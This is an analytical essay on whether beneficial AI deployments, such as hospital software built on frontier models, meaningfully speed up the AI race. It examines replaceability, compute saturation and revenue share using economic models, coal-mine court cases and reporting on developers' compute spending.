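# Does beneficial AI deployment speed up the AI race? How to judge the argument that its effect is negligible

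## What the argument says and how to state it so that it can be tested

Beneficial deployment of artificial intelligence (AI) means using an AI system in a way intended to help people or reduce risk, such as reading medical scans, finding software flaws before attackers do, or helping negotiators reach an agreement. Many of these uses run on models from a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that compete to build the most capable systems. People who work on AI safety often call this competition a race, and many of them think it is already moving too fast for anyone to make the resulting systems safe. Anyone who builds or funds a beneficial application therefore has to ask whether the work speeds up the race. A common answer is that it does, but too little to matter.

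The worry is that beneficial deployment helps AI companies build their next models. When a hospital adopts an AI system, part of what it pays, directly or through a software vendor, goes to the company that made the model. As that revenue grows, investors expect more of it and put in money, which the company spends on chips to train the next model. Publicity can have some of the same effect without any payment, since a news story about a model that detected a tumour brings in customers and recruits.

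Revenue at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Three weeks later Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. The money kept arriving even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then called for a slowdown in the development of advanced models, as Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) noted. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company will slow down only together with the rest of the industry, not on its own.

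### The terms

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models at a given time. They use their computers for frontier training, which covers the research and the very large computations that produce a new model, and for serving, which means running a finished model to answer customers. The two compete for chips, since a chip that is answering a doctor's question is not training anything at that moment. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at most 27% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers.

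Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly chips and data centres. The biggest spenders are the cloud companies, which rent machines to the developers and in some cases train frontier models themselves. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend in 2026 and got $720–740 billion.

Race speed is how soon leading developers reach a given level of AI capability. Race intensity is how much safety and care developers give up to go faster. People conflate the two, but one can change without the other. Suppose a popular medical product lifts the third-placed developer to within a month of the leader. The date at which anyone first reaches the next level of capability may not change, since the leader was going to get there first anyway. But with a rival so close, the leader may cut a round of safety testing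 short. Showing that a deployment leaves the date unchanged therefore does not rule out an increase in race intensity.

The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between the world with the action and the world that would have existed without it. The whole dispute is about this difference. Both sides accept that a hospital's subscription fee goes to the developer, but they disagree about what the developer and everyone else would have done without it.

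### Three separate replies

People who call the effect of a useful deployment negligible may mean any of three things, and they often shift between them within a paragraph.

One reply is replaceability, the claim that others would have done the same thing. A founder who builds a triage tool on Claude may say that if her company did not build it, a competitor would, and Claude's developer would receive the same fees.

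Another is saturation, the claim that extra money no longer buys extra speed because progress waits on something else, such as chips, electricity, skilled people, or the time that experiments take. Some evidence suggests that cash is not the binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage limits output. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the middle of 2026 and still held about $131 billion of it. Tom's Hardware quoted the company as saying that customer demand "exceeds available compute". But a company that cannot get more chips this year can order chips for 2028, and Anthropic has signed computing contracts that Tom's Hardware put at roughly $800 billion. Extra money may well buy no speed over the next quarter but quite a lot over the next three years, so a claim of saturation needs to state the period it covers.

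According to the small-share reply, the deployment does add money and money does add speed, but the sums are small. For example, a hospital network might pay a frontier developer $10 million a year. (This contract and the other hospital and vendor examples below are invented.) That is about 0.012% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. On the crude assumption that a developer's yearly progress is proportional to its revenue, the contract adds about 65 minutes of progress a year.

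The proportional assumption could overstate the effect, because serving the hospital uses money and chips, or understate it, because investors may respond to each dollar of revenue with several dollars of capital. The percentage also depends a lot on the denominator. The same $10 million is about 0.0014% of the four cloud companies' capex for 2026, but about 0.08%, or roughly sixty times as much, of what Anthropic was spending on computing for training, research and internal use at its first-half rate. A developer's own spending on research and training is the better denominator because it is closer to the quantity in dispute. Capex will appeal to people who want the effect to look small, but it pays for a great deal of computing that has nothing to do with frontier models.

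Any of the three replies can be true while the others are false:

- A government puts a $3 billion software-defence contract out to tender and three frontier developers bid. The sum is large by anyone's standards, but if one bidder drops out another will take the work. Replaceability holds, small share fails, and what the award mainly changes is which developer gets the money.
- A charity builds a maternal-health assistant in a language that no commercial vendor supports. Nobody else was going to do it, so replaceability fails, yet the fees are trivial.
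- A developer has customers queuing and every chip in use. For as long as that lasts, neither the size of a new contract nor its uniqueness makes much difference to training, and saturation holds without help from the other two.

A little algebra makes the relation between them clearer. Write

$$\Delta t = (1 - r)\,(sD + h)$$

where $\Delta t$ is the number of days by which the deployment brings forward some given capability, $D$ is the money it brings to frontier developers, and $s$ is the number of days that each extra dollar buys. The term $h$ stands for days that come through changed beliefs, when investors or rivals see the deployment and act differently, whatever cash changed hands. And $r$ is the fraction of all this that would have happened anyway. Replaceability is the claim that $r$ is close to 1. Saturation is the claim that $s$ is close to 0. Small share is the claim that $D$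 is tiny.

The replies can make the estimate very small even if none of them is wholly right, because their effects multiply. This favours the argument. If nine-tenths of the hospital contract would have gone ahead anyway, and the money adds only half as much speed as proportionality implies, the 65 minutes shrink to about three.

But two of the three reasons don't fully account for $h$. Small share is only about cash, and a deployment can influence people far out of proportion to the cash it brings in. In a discussion under the post *What would stop you from paying for an LLM*, one commenter guessed that a subscription to an AI company matters mainly because it shows growth and willingness to pay, more than for the money. That is only a guess, but the objection is relevant because it can hold even if the arithmetic about shares is correct. Saturation covers the part of $h$ that works through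 investors, because their excitement cannot speed up a developer that money cannot speed up. It doesn't cover a rival that speeds up out of fear. Only replaceability covers the whole bracket, and only if the substitute would have been equally visible.

Small share also differs in that a small $D$ only puts a rough upper limit on the effect through money, whereas the effect would be zero if $r$ were exactly 1 or $s$ exactly 0.

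### Forethought's version

The most careful short statement of the argument is in an appendix by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, published by the research organisation Forethought. Their main paper, *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), urges people who worry about catastrophic risk to speed up certain AI applications, including forecasting tools, automated negotiation, treaty verification and automated safety research. An obvious objection is that speeding up any AI application might speed up AI in general. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) addresses this objection first, after acknowledging that people disagree about how seriously to take it.

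Some AI applications, such as automated negotiation, seem peripheral to core AI progress, since a better negotiation tool does not help anyone train a better model. Such an application can therefore affect timelines (the dates by which very powerful AI arrives) in only two ways. It can add to general hype and so draw in investment, which shortens timelines, or it can pull talented people away from other areas of AI, which lengthens them. These effects work against each other, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think the net effect is probably very small. They conclude that the most important effects of a well-chosen application with real benefits will very likely be on something other than timelines.

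Some applications are an exception because they could have more than a trivial effect on timelines if they succeed. For example, techniques that automate research in one field may help to automate it in another. Where that happens, Forethought weighs the lost time against the benefit of having the application earlier.

This claim is more modest than people sometimes make it sound. It covers only peripheral applications selected for their benefits, and it gives no number for either channel. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the net effect is small because the hype and talent effects are each small or because two larger effects cancel. The difference matters because larger effects may not cancel in a particular case. The talent channel also works only if the people it draws in would otherwise have worked on something closer to the frontier. An engineer who leaves a frontier developer to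 build negotiation software slows that developer slightly, but an engineer who leaves a bank to do the same work does not slow frontier development.

The list of channels also looks incomplete. It omits the fees that applications pay to the developers whose models they run on, unless "increasing investment" is meant to include them. That omission was perhaps forgivable in March 2025, when developers' revenue was much smaller. Anthropic's revenue was $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The list also omits rivals' reactions, and therefore race intensity, because the appendix covers only timelines.

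The exception at the end of the passage covers more than its placement suggests. Automated AI safety research is among the applications that Forethought most wants to accelerate, and it is hard to see how one could build a system that does good alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) without learning a lot about building systems that do AI research in general. Software defence may be similar, since a model that finds and repairs flaws in large programs is presumably also better at helping engineers write training code. If so, "peripheral" is least plausible as a description of some of the applications with the strongest safety case.

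### What a testable claim must fix

The claim that useful applications do not affect the race is too vague to test. A testable version must specify four things.

A testable version of the argument has to name the deployment. "AI in medicine" covers everything from a rural clinic that runs a free model on its own computer, and may send the developer nothing, to a drug company that pays a frontier developer hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The description should include which model the deployment uses, who pays whom, roughly how much, and whether building the deployment requires new techniques that others could reuse for frontier training.

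A testable version of the argument has to name the comparison world, which can affect the verdict more than any other choice. The discussion under *A BOTEC estimating the effects of an AI capabilities project* (a BOTEC is a back-of-the-envelope calculation) gives an example. The author had judged a machine-learning engineer's side project by how much an average project of that kind changes timelines, but accepted in reply to a commenter that this may tell us little. If most of the work that advances the frontier happens at the major developers, then an engineer who works on a side project instead of joining one of them has slowed things down. If the engineer would otherwise have done no work on AI capabilities, the same project has sped things up, if only slightly. The author added that the answer depends on what the engineer would really have done otherwise, and that people have an incentive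 to imagine whichever alternative makes their plans look good.

The unit of measurement also matters, because an effect that is small in dollars may not be small in other units. Dollars are easy to count and are the natural unit for how much a deployment adds to a developer's budget, but they matter only for their effects. Days measure race speed, meaning how much sooner someone reaches a given capability. The gap between rivals, in months of progress, is a rough stand-in for race intensity, on the theory that a developer with a comfortable lead can be more careful. Converting dollars to days requires an assumption about what money buys, and converting days to the gap requires one about who gets the money. A contract that moves from the leading developer to the second-placed one adds no dollars to the industry but may still narrow the gap.

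Lastly, a testable version of the argument specifies who is making the decision, because both the size of the effect and the chance that someone else would have acted anyway depend on it. A hospital manager choosing between two vendors controls one contract. A foundation that plans to fund fifty medical applications has to count their combined effect, and cannot dismiss each one as a small addition to the other forty-nine. A frontier developer that launches its own medical product may also prompt its rivals to respond, which was the central issue in the 2023 dispute over OpenAI's ChatGPT. A vendor can argue that another vendor would have stepped in, but when a government decides whether its whole health service will use such tools, there is often no one else who could take its place.

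A testable version of the full claim might be that if a certain hospital network signs a $10 million annual contract in 2027 for note-taking software that runs on a frontier model, instead of signing a similar one eighteen months later, no developer will reach the next level of capability more than an hour sooner, and the gap between the top two developers will change by less than a day. Every part of this claim is open to dispute. For example, an economist could argue that the speedup would be more than an hour, or a hospital administrator could argue that the network would not have waited eighteen months.

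### Where the claim usually goes wrong

The most common mistake is to go from "a small share" to "no effect". In a thread under *Jacob Watts's quick takes*, a commenter advised people not to worry about paying $20 a month to an AI company they disapprove of, and suggested that donating $10 a year to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks, would more than make up for it. When asked why the ratio should be 1 to 24, the commenter said they had not really thought about it and did not intend to. Not thinking about it is reasonable for a $20 subscription, but suggesting an offset still implies that the effect is above zero. At the same ratio, the offsetting donation for the $10 million hospital contract would be a little over $400,000 a year, enough to be noticeable in a hospital's budget.

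The hospital contract is a tiny part of a developer's revenue, but it is also a tiny part of the world's medicine. If the harm from speeding up the race is tiny because the contract is tiny, so is the benefit, and the ratio of the two should decide the matter. That ratio would stay roughly the same if the contract were a thousand times larger, unless the effects stopped being proportional at some point. The useful finding would be that the harm per dollar is low compared with the good per dollar, which doesn't follow from one person spending little.

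The other mistake is to treat "it would have happened" as if it meant "it would have happened just as soon". Suppose that without a certain vendor, hospitals would have bought the same software from a competitor nine months later. The vendor has then brought forward nine months of revenue for the developer, along with whatever investors and rivals learned from seeing the product work. That is much less than the full value of the contract but more than nothing.

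People who make the case for beneficial deployment have particular reason to be careful here, because their case usually depends on timing. Forethought argues that even a small speed-up can matter if it puts a protective capability in place before the dangerous one it guards against. If an application would have arrived on the same day without its builders, they have added nothing to the race or to safety. If their work brings it forward by six months, they can claim six months of benefit but must also count six months of any effect it has on the race, even though the benefit is probably far larger for a well-chosen application.

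Anyone who wants to check the argument for a particular deployment has seven tests to run:

1. Find out who would have done the same thing otherwise, and how much later.
2. Ask whether the extra demand leads anyone to add computing power or only adds to the queue for a fixed supply.
3. Follow an extra dollar of revenue through the developer's accounts and see how much of it is left for frontier training.
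4. Judge whether the deployment would surprise investors or rivals enough to change what they spend or how carefully they test.
5. Check whether rivalry between companies and between states already fixes the pace so firmly that a change in revenue or belief could not move it.
6. Add up all the deployments that the same reasoning would excuse, and see whether the total is still small.
7. Compare whatever race effect remains with the benefit, over the same period and against the same comparison world.

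## Would the same thing have happened without this deployment?

When a founder says that a competitor would have built her triage tool anyway, the counterfactual effect of her deployment still depends on how much of her business the competitor would have won, and how soon. Even if rivals would have reached three-quarters of her customers within two years and never reached the rest, the effect would include all the business from the remaining quarter and up to two years of earlier business from the others.

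If a deployment doesn't happen, another supplier may build the same application, or the customers may spend the same budget on other AI products. A hospital that can't buy note-taking software might buy a billing chatbot that runs on the same developer's model. The developer gets paid either way, but the doctors still have to type their own notes. So a deployment's effect on the race can be easier to replace than its benefit, though sometimes the reverse is true.

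### What happens when one supplier drops out

Economists explain replacement through prices. When a supplier leaves a market, the reduced supply raises the price, so other suppliers sell more and some customers buy less until supply and demand match again. How much each side contributes depends on its elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity it sells or buys changes when the price changes by 1%.

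Suppose hospitals buy 100 million AI-written notes a year, and a vendor that supplies 4 million of them closes. Suppose the elasticity of demand is 1 and the elasticity of supply is 3. (All of these numbers are invented.) If the price rises by 1%, hospitals buy about 1 million fewer notes and the remaining vendors sell about 3 million more. Together these changes account for the missing 4 million, so the price settles there. Hospitals therefore lose about 1 million notes a year, or 25% of what the vendor used to sell.

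In general, let $x$ be the vendor's share of the market, $E_d$ and $E_s$ the elasticities of demand and supply (both as positive numbers), and $p$ the proportional rise in price. The gap closes when

$$E_d\,p + E_s\,p = x, \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{x}{E_d + E_s}$$

The net fall in quantity is the part that customers give up:

$$E_d\,p = x \cdot \frac{E_d}{E_d + E_s}$$

The same reasoning applies to a new customer. If a hospital network that never used such software now wants 4 million notes a year, the price again rises by 1%. Vendors produce about 3 million more notes, and existing customers give up about 1 million. Total output rises by $x \cdot E_s/(E_d + E_s)$, or 75% of the new demand.

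Rivals fully replace a departing vendor's sales only if customers buy the same amount at any price ($E_d = 0$) or rivals can supply any amount at the current price ($E_s$ infinite). Real markets can come close. If the supply elasticity were 10 instead of 3, only 9% of the vendor's sales would disappear. But 100% replacement is the end point of the range, so anyone who assumes it needs a reason.

An application vendor sells notes to hospitals and buys model access from a developer, so its closure would affect both markets. If it closes, a quarter of its notes go unwritten, and demand for model access falls by a quarter of what the vendor used. If the elasticities in the market for model access are also 1 and 3, other customers take up a quarter of the freed capacity and total use falls by the other three quarters. The closure then reduces use of the developer's models by 0.25 × 0.75, or about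 19% of what the vendor used.

Money doesn't follow usage exactly. With a demand elasticity of 1, existing customers respond to a 1% higher price by buying 1% less, so they spend what they spent before. The new customer's spending is then a pure addition to sellers' revenue, even though it has crowded out a quarter of its own volume. People who say that a developer short of chips would have sold the same capacity to somebody else may be right about the capacity and still wrong about the revenue. (This assumes that prices move. If the developer holds its price fixed and lets customers queue, an extra customer adds little of either for as long as the queue lasts.)

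The formula assumes small changes, competing suppliers and products that are close substitutes, but medical software products often aren't close substitutes. It also describes the market only after it has finished adjusting to a change, which Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt at Forethought suggest might take a year or two. Suppose that rivals replace none of a vendor's sales at first, then steadily more over two years, until only a quarter remain unreplaced. Over five years, the vendor is responsible for 1.25 years' worth of sales during the adjustment and another 0.75 afterwards. That is two years' worth out of five, or 40%, whereas the formula alone would give 25%.

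The 1 and 3 are not estimates for AI. A vendor who wants to rely on this calculation could look at what customers did when a competitor closed, raised its prices or had a long outage.

The same arithmetic applies to the long-running debate about replaceability in career choice. An engineer with an offer from a frontier developer may reason that if she declines, the next candidate will do the job nearly as well. She is an extra supplier of labour, so with a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 3, her entry adds about a quarter of an engineer to total employment in the field. But if developers would hire every qualified engineer they could find, their demand is very elastic and she adds nearly one full engineer. The candidate she displaces also takes another job, perhaps at a rival developer.

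### Courts and the coal that someone else would mine

Mining companies and the officials who license them have long made an argument of the same form. *Market Substitution, Climate Change and Coal Royalty Revenue in Queensland and NSW* (Fulcher and O'Shaughnessy, 2023) puts it as "if we don't mine it, someone else will", so refusing a mine would not reduce emissions. Several courts have examined this claim against evidence, which rarely happens with the AI version.

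In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, reviewed four coal leases in Wyoming. The leases would keep two mines open longer, and those mines together produced about a fifth of the country's coal. The Bureau of Land Management, which grants such leases, accepted that burning the coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 6% of US emissions in 2008. But it concluded that refusing the leases would make no appreciable difference, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal.

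The court called this the "perfect substitution assumption" and rejected it for two reasons. The Bureau had offered no data on where the replacement coal would come from, how fast other mines could dig it or what it would cost. The assumption also contradicted basic economics, because power companies burn less coal when it costs more. The Bureau itself had written that coal from this region was gaining customers because it was cheaper, and that any replacement would cost more.

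The Bureau inferred from forecasts of rising coal demand that losing one source of supply would not matter. The judges called this a "long logical leap". A forecast of growth does not show how much that growth depends on one source. People make the same leap about AI when they point out that developers' revenue is multiplying every year and conclude that a particular contract has no effect.

The court found better numbers in a government energy report that the Bureau had relied on for other purposes. In one scenario for 2030, coal cost 52% more than in the main forecast and the country used 16% less of it, which implies a demand elasticity of about 0.3. In another, coal cost 29% less and the country used 7% more, which implies an elasticity of about 0.24.

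The court did not estimate how much of the coal other mines would have replaced. With a demand elasticity of 0.3, the formula implies that without the leases, total coal use would have fallen by about 9% of the leased amount if the supply elasticity is 3, and by about 23% if it is 1. Both supply figures are guesses, and the formula is rough for a change as large as a fifth of the market. Still, the Bureau could probably have defended the claim that other mines would replace most of the coal. But even a 9% fall would have avoided about 35 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, before subtracting the emissions from whatever fuel replaced the coal.

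The court ruled on the quality of the Bureau's reasoning, under a standard that gives agencies a lot of latitude. The judges left the leases in place, and companies were already mining three of the four tracts. But the economic point did not depend on views about the climate. Judge Baldock declined to join his colleagues' remarks on climate science but agreed with them about supply and demand.

In Australia, the New South Wales Land and Environment Court (2019) heard a similar argument about a proposed mine at Rocky Hill, which would have produced coking coal for steelmaking. The company's expert said that if Australian mines did not meet demand, investment would flow to mines in countries such as India and Indonesia, some of which might have lower environmental standards. The judge found this unproven, noting that India had imposed a tax on coal and that other countries might follow Australia's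 lead and refuse new mines. The company also had not shown how prices would compare, which would affect how far coal from one mine could replace coal from another.

The judge also saw a logical flaw, reasoning that a mine with an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because some hypothetical mine might cause the same impact. This is a reasonable position on whether to license a mine, but it is less helpful for estimating a counterfactual effect, which depends on what the other mine would do. The judge's point that the other mine is hypothetical does carry over, because an uncertain replacement should not fully cancel a definite effect. If the replacement has a 60% chance of happening, it cancels 60% of the expected effect.

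The Rocky Hill judgment also contains a tension. The judge accepted that other Australian mines, existing or already approved, could meet the demand for coking coal, and concluded that steelmakers did not need Rocky Hill. But if those mines would have supplied the coal instead, refusing Rocky Hill would have prevented fewer emissions than its output suggests. This made little difference to the decision, because the judge thought the mine's effects on the landscape and the local community were reason enough to refuse it.

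The Land Court of Queensland accepted the claim in *Hancock Coal Pty Ltd v Kelly & Ors* (2014), finding that global emissions from burning coal "will not fall" if the proposed Alpha mine did not go ahead. The lawyers Zillmann, Kilvert and Thorpe explain in *Alpha Coal Mine clears further hurdle as climate change challenge is dismissed* that Queensland's Court of Appeal let the result stand in 2016 without checking the economics. It did so because the Land Court had made a finding of fact, which judges on that kind of appeal do not reopen.

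The appeal's entry in the litigation database Climate Case Chart, *Coast and Country Association of Queensland Inc. v. Smith*, gives the reasoning behind the claim, which is that demand, not supply, drives the coal market. In the formula, this means $E_d$ is close to zero. That may be closer to the truth for a country with few alternatives to coal than for the United States, but the American figures of 0.24 to 0.3 are a reason not to assume it without evidence about buyers.

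The 2014 judgment describes the Alpha mine as a "watershed issue" for the Galilee Basin, then an undeveloped coalfield, because it would bring infrastructure that other mines could use. A first project can therefore create the suppliers who would later count as its replacements. Similarly, the first hospital system to get an AI diagnostic tool through a regulator may make it easier for competitors to follow, in which case it is partly responsible for their later arrival.

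Eight years later, the same court reached the opposite conclusion about another mine in the same basin, in *Waratah Coal Pty Ltd v Youth Verdict Ltd & Ors (No 6)* (Land Court of Queensland, 2022). The company argued that its coal would displace dirtier coal, so the mine would not change total emissions and might even help the climate. The court's president rejected both claims. She accepted that the coal might displace other supply, but thought it would most likely displace coal of similar quality.

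Another version of the argument relies on uncertainty. In a case about extending two coal mines in New South Wales, the companies' lawyer said the environment minister had never found that other mines would replace the coal, according to the campaign site Living Wonders. He said she had listed replacement among many variables that left her unable to be satisfied that the mines would have an impact. The Federal Court of Australia dismissed the challenge to her decision in *Environment Council of Central Queensland v Minister for the Environment and Water* (2024), mostly because of how the judges read her reasons, so the case settles little about substitution. But uncertainty about how much others would replace is a reason to estimate a range of effects rather than assume the effect is zero.

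Coal is a commodity, so one mine's output can often replace another's. If the Bureau could not show perfect substitution for coal, a vendor will probably find it at least as hard to show for software that took two years to fit into a hospital's records system. But a software company can serve a new customer much faster than a mining company can open a pit, so partial replacement may arrive sooner. In either case, anyone who claims replacement should be able to name the substitute, show that it has the capacity, and say what it would cost.

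### If the harm would have happened anyway, so would the good

If a competitor would have launched an identical triage tool on the same day, the founder has added nothing to the race or to patients' care. The only effect of her launch is that she and her investors gave up whatever else they could have done with their time and money.

Partial replacement is less simple, because the benefit needs a replaceable fraction of its own, $r_b$, alongside the race effect's $r$. If $B$ is the benefit before allowing for replacement and $C$ is the race cost on the same basis, measured in the same units, then

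$$\text{net effect} = (1 - r_b)\,B - (1 - r)\,C$$

When the two fractions are equal, this becomes $(1 - r)(B - C)$. Replaceability then makes the net effect smaller without changing its sign or the ratio of benefit to cost, so it can't turn a harmful deployment into a good one.

The table gives a deployment a benefit of 100 and a race cost of 40, in arbitrary units.

| Would have happened anyway | Benefit left | Race cost left | Net effect |
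|---|---|---|---|
| None of either | 100 | 40 | +60 |
| 90% of both | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| 20% of the benefit, 90% of the race cost | 80 | 4 | +76 |
| 90% of the benefit, 20% of the race cost | 10 | 32 | −22 |

The replaceability argument strengthens the case for deployment only in the third row, where the benefit is hard to replace and the race effect is easy to replace. There, a deployment that looks harmful at first can turn out to be worthwhile. For example, if the benefit is 40 and the race harm is 100, the row's percentages leave a benefit of 32 and a race harm of 10.

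A situation like the third row can arise when customers have a fixed AI budget. Suppose a group of hospitals pays $10 million a year in developer fees through a note-taking vendor, and rivals would replace 75% of those fees if the vendor closed. The remaining $2.5 million would stay in the hospitals' budgets, and they would spend 40% of it on other products that use the same developers' models. The developers would lose $1.5 million, or 15% of the original fees, while the hospitals would lose 25% of the notes. So 85% of the race effect would have happened without the vendor, compared with 75% of the benefit, or slightly more if the other products do some good. Allowing for replacement therefore makes the ratio of benefit to race effect about 1.7 times as high, which is a modest improvement.

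The fourth row describes a vendor that builds on a frontier model when a competitor was about to offer equally good software on a small open-weight model that hospitals can download and run themselves. Without the vendor, patients would have received nearly the same care, but the frontier developer would not have earned the vendor's fees.

Forethought discusses whether the benefits would have come anyway in a separate appendix, on why it is hard to speed up an application by much. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. Investment by people who care about the benefit may only displace work that the market would have paid for, so that progress returns to its old path once they stop. Automation may make the same work very cheap to copy later. The work may also become obsolete, as earlier machine-translation tools did when deep learning arrived. Forethought takes these points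 seriously but doesn't think they are decisive. A speed-up can still be worthwhile if it comes at a crucial time, even if its effect soon disappears, or if it lasts reasonably long, perhaps because early progress compounds.

It recommends looking for places where these pressures are weak, such as applications that the market rewards poorly and work that depends on human input or on experiments limited by the speed of biological processes. Because systems change quickly, it also recommends shorter-term gains and general resources, such as high-quality datasets, over add-ons built for one model.

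Following this advice mostly keeps the effect on the race small. An application that the market rewards poorly is hard to replace, so its benefit largely wouldn't have happened otherwise, and it usually pays developers little, at least at first. But Forethought also suggests demonstrating an application's value so that the market takes it up. A successful demonstration brings in other companies, which multiplies the benefit but also adds to what developers are paid. If the founder of a maternal-health service claims credit for the twenty services that copied hers, she should also count the fees from all twenty-one toward her effect on the race.

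### Signs that someone is claiming both

Few people claim outright that their work is irreplaceable for patients and fully replaceable for the race. The two claims tend to turn up in different documents, or several pages apart, and a few signs give them away:

- The grant application says that nobody else is working on the problem, and the answer to safety critics says that somebody else would do it. Both can be true if "it" means the application in one place and the fees in the other, but the author should say so.
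- The comparison changes. The benefit calculation compares the tool with having no tool, and the race calculation compares it with a rival product on the same model.
- The dates change. The author counts the benefit from launch, with every month of earlier access as a gain, but dismisses the race effect because things would have ended up in the same place eventually. People make this move about research as well, for instance when they say that training models on human feedback would have come anyway, without saying when.
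- The author assumes that customers would have spent the money on AI regardless, and also that whatever they bought instead would have done nobody any good. For some budgets this is right. It needs an argument, because it is the whole reason why the two fractions differ.
- The only evidence of replacement is a growth chart.

The easiest way to avoid all of these is to write down one comparison world, with names and dates, and measure both effects against it. For the triage tool, the second-largest vendor might reach the same hospitals eighteen months later with software built on the same developer's model, and the hospitals might meanwhile spend a third of the money on other AI products. The founder can then claim eighteen months of better triage, minus any good those other products did. She has to weigh that against eighteen months of developer fees, minus a third.

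## Does extra demand add computing power, or is supply fixed?

When hospitals adopt an AI triage tool eighteen months earlier than they otherwise would have, the developer of the underlying model also needs chips to answer their queries eighteen months earlier. The developer can take those chips from other work or get more. Taking them from other work may even slow frontier training slightly, whereas getting more helps to enlarge the stock of computing power that the developer also uses to train its next model.

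Whether extra demand adds computing power depends on what limits supply. If the limit is chips, memory, electricity or buildings, one customer's extra use displaces someone else's, because nobody can deliver more for the moment. If the limit is finance, extra revenue adds capacity, because factories and builders would deliver more if someone paid them. The saturation reply is in effect a claim that the first kind of limit applies.

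The substitution formula from the previous section covers both cases. A fraction $E_s/(E_d + E_s)$ of new demand becomes extra output, and existing buyers give up the rest. If the elasticity of demand for compute ($E_d$) is 1 and suppliers can barely respond within a year, with an elasticity ($E_s$) of 0.1, then 9% of the new demand becomes extra compute and 91% displaces other use. If suppliers have had a few years to build and their elasticity is 3, then 75% becomes extra compute. Both supply figures are guesses, but the answer clearly depends on the period. If the low figure holds for the first eighteen months and the high one after that, a three-year contract adds an average of 42% of the compute it uses, and a five-year contract adds 55%.

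Spending figures can't show which supply elasticity is right. With a demand elasticity of 1, a 1% increase in demand raises total spending on compute by about 1% whether supply is tight or flexible. Higher prices account for about nine-tenths of that increase when supply is tight and a quarter when it is flexible, and additional compute accounts for the rest. Data-centre budgets could therefore break records every quarter while much of the money went to memory-chip makers that had raised their prices.

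Fast growth doesn't settle whether extra demand adds computing power either. Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power this year and aims to double that next year, according to people who spoke to the New York Times for *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*, published in The Indian Express. The saturation claim is that supply would not have grown even more if demand had been a little higher. If every available electrician and transformer is already in use, capacity can double on schedule without an extra customer adding anything to it.

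### Signs of a physical shortage

Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2026 repeated the claim that demand exceeds its compute, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). A company selling shares has a reason to say this, since a chip shortage is a more flattering explanation for any missed sales than weak demand.

Still, Anthropic has behaved like a company short of chips. The Indian Express reported that it limited free use and raised some prices when its coding tool became popular. In spring 2026 it capped usage during peak hours, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). In the third quarter it rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, for "significantly more" than it pays under multi-year contracts. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this expense, along with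 $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. The company told investors that it expects to use more short-term compute in the near future.

A shortage at one developer may not be a shortage across the industry, though. Axios also reported that when Anthropic capped usage, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. A hospital that hit Anthropic's cap could have moved to OpenAI, whose chips were apparently less busy at the time. If so, an extra Claude customer displaced another, who then used spare capacity elsewhere, and total compute use rose.

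The short-term compute seems to have come from a rival. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, earned $5,028 million in the third quarter from an unnamed customer. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that this nearly matches Anthropic's $5.0 billion and that Bloomberg had identified the customer as Anthropic, though neither company's filing makes the connection. If Bloomberg is right, Anthropic's extra demand mostly moved existing chips from one developer to another. That can change the gap between rivals, and so race intensity, without adding compute in the short run. The rent also gives SpaceX money and a reason to build more. The company plans to invest $278 billion in 2027, compared with $88.1 billion in 2026, according to the Ukrainian news site Finance.ua.

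Shortages of electricity and labour are part of what limits the supply of computing power. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said in September that finding compute was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress" and described a huge shortage of power and labour. According to The Indian Express, one of Anthropic's data centres is going up in upstate New York, where its builder and the owners of the Buffalo Bills' football stadium were after the same electricians. The builder and Anthropic asked the local union for the names of electricians who would travel from elsewhere, although this made the project more expensive. Anthropic originally wanted sites of more than 200 megawatts but has started to consider ones as small as 50, which it would supplement with batteries and natural gas.

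These stories show that supply elasticity is low but not zero. Anthropic got electricians sooner by paying more. But the electricians who travelled to Buffalo left some other project, possibly another data centre, so one company's success in building faster by paying more overstates how much the whole industry could speed up that way.

Microsoft is a clearer example because it had both customers and cash. It planned to spend $50 billion on capex and finance leases in the quarter to September but spent $45.2 billion, according to *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site udn. It spent less because some outside companies that rent chips to it delivered capacity late. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, quoted Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." An additional hospital on Microsoft's cloud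 that autumn would therefore have had to wait for capacity.

Even here, what looks to Microsoft like a shortage of chips could be a shortage of credit for the suppliers that were supposed to install them. The late suppliers were "neoclouds", young companies that borrow heavily to build data centres and rent them out. Their shares had been volatile for weeks because investors feared that higher interest rates would make their debts too expensive, udn reported. But none of the companies blamed the delays on a lack of loans.

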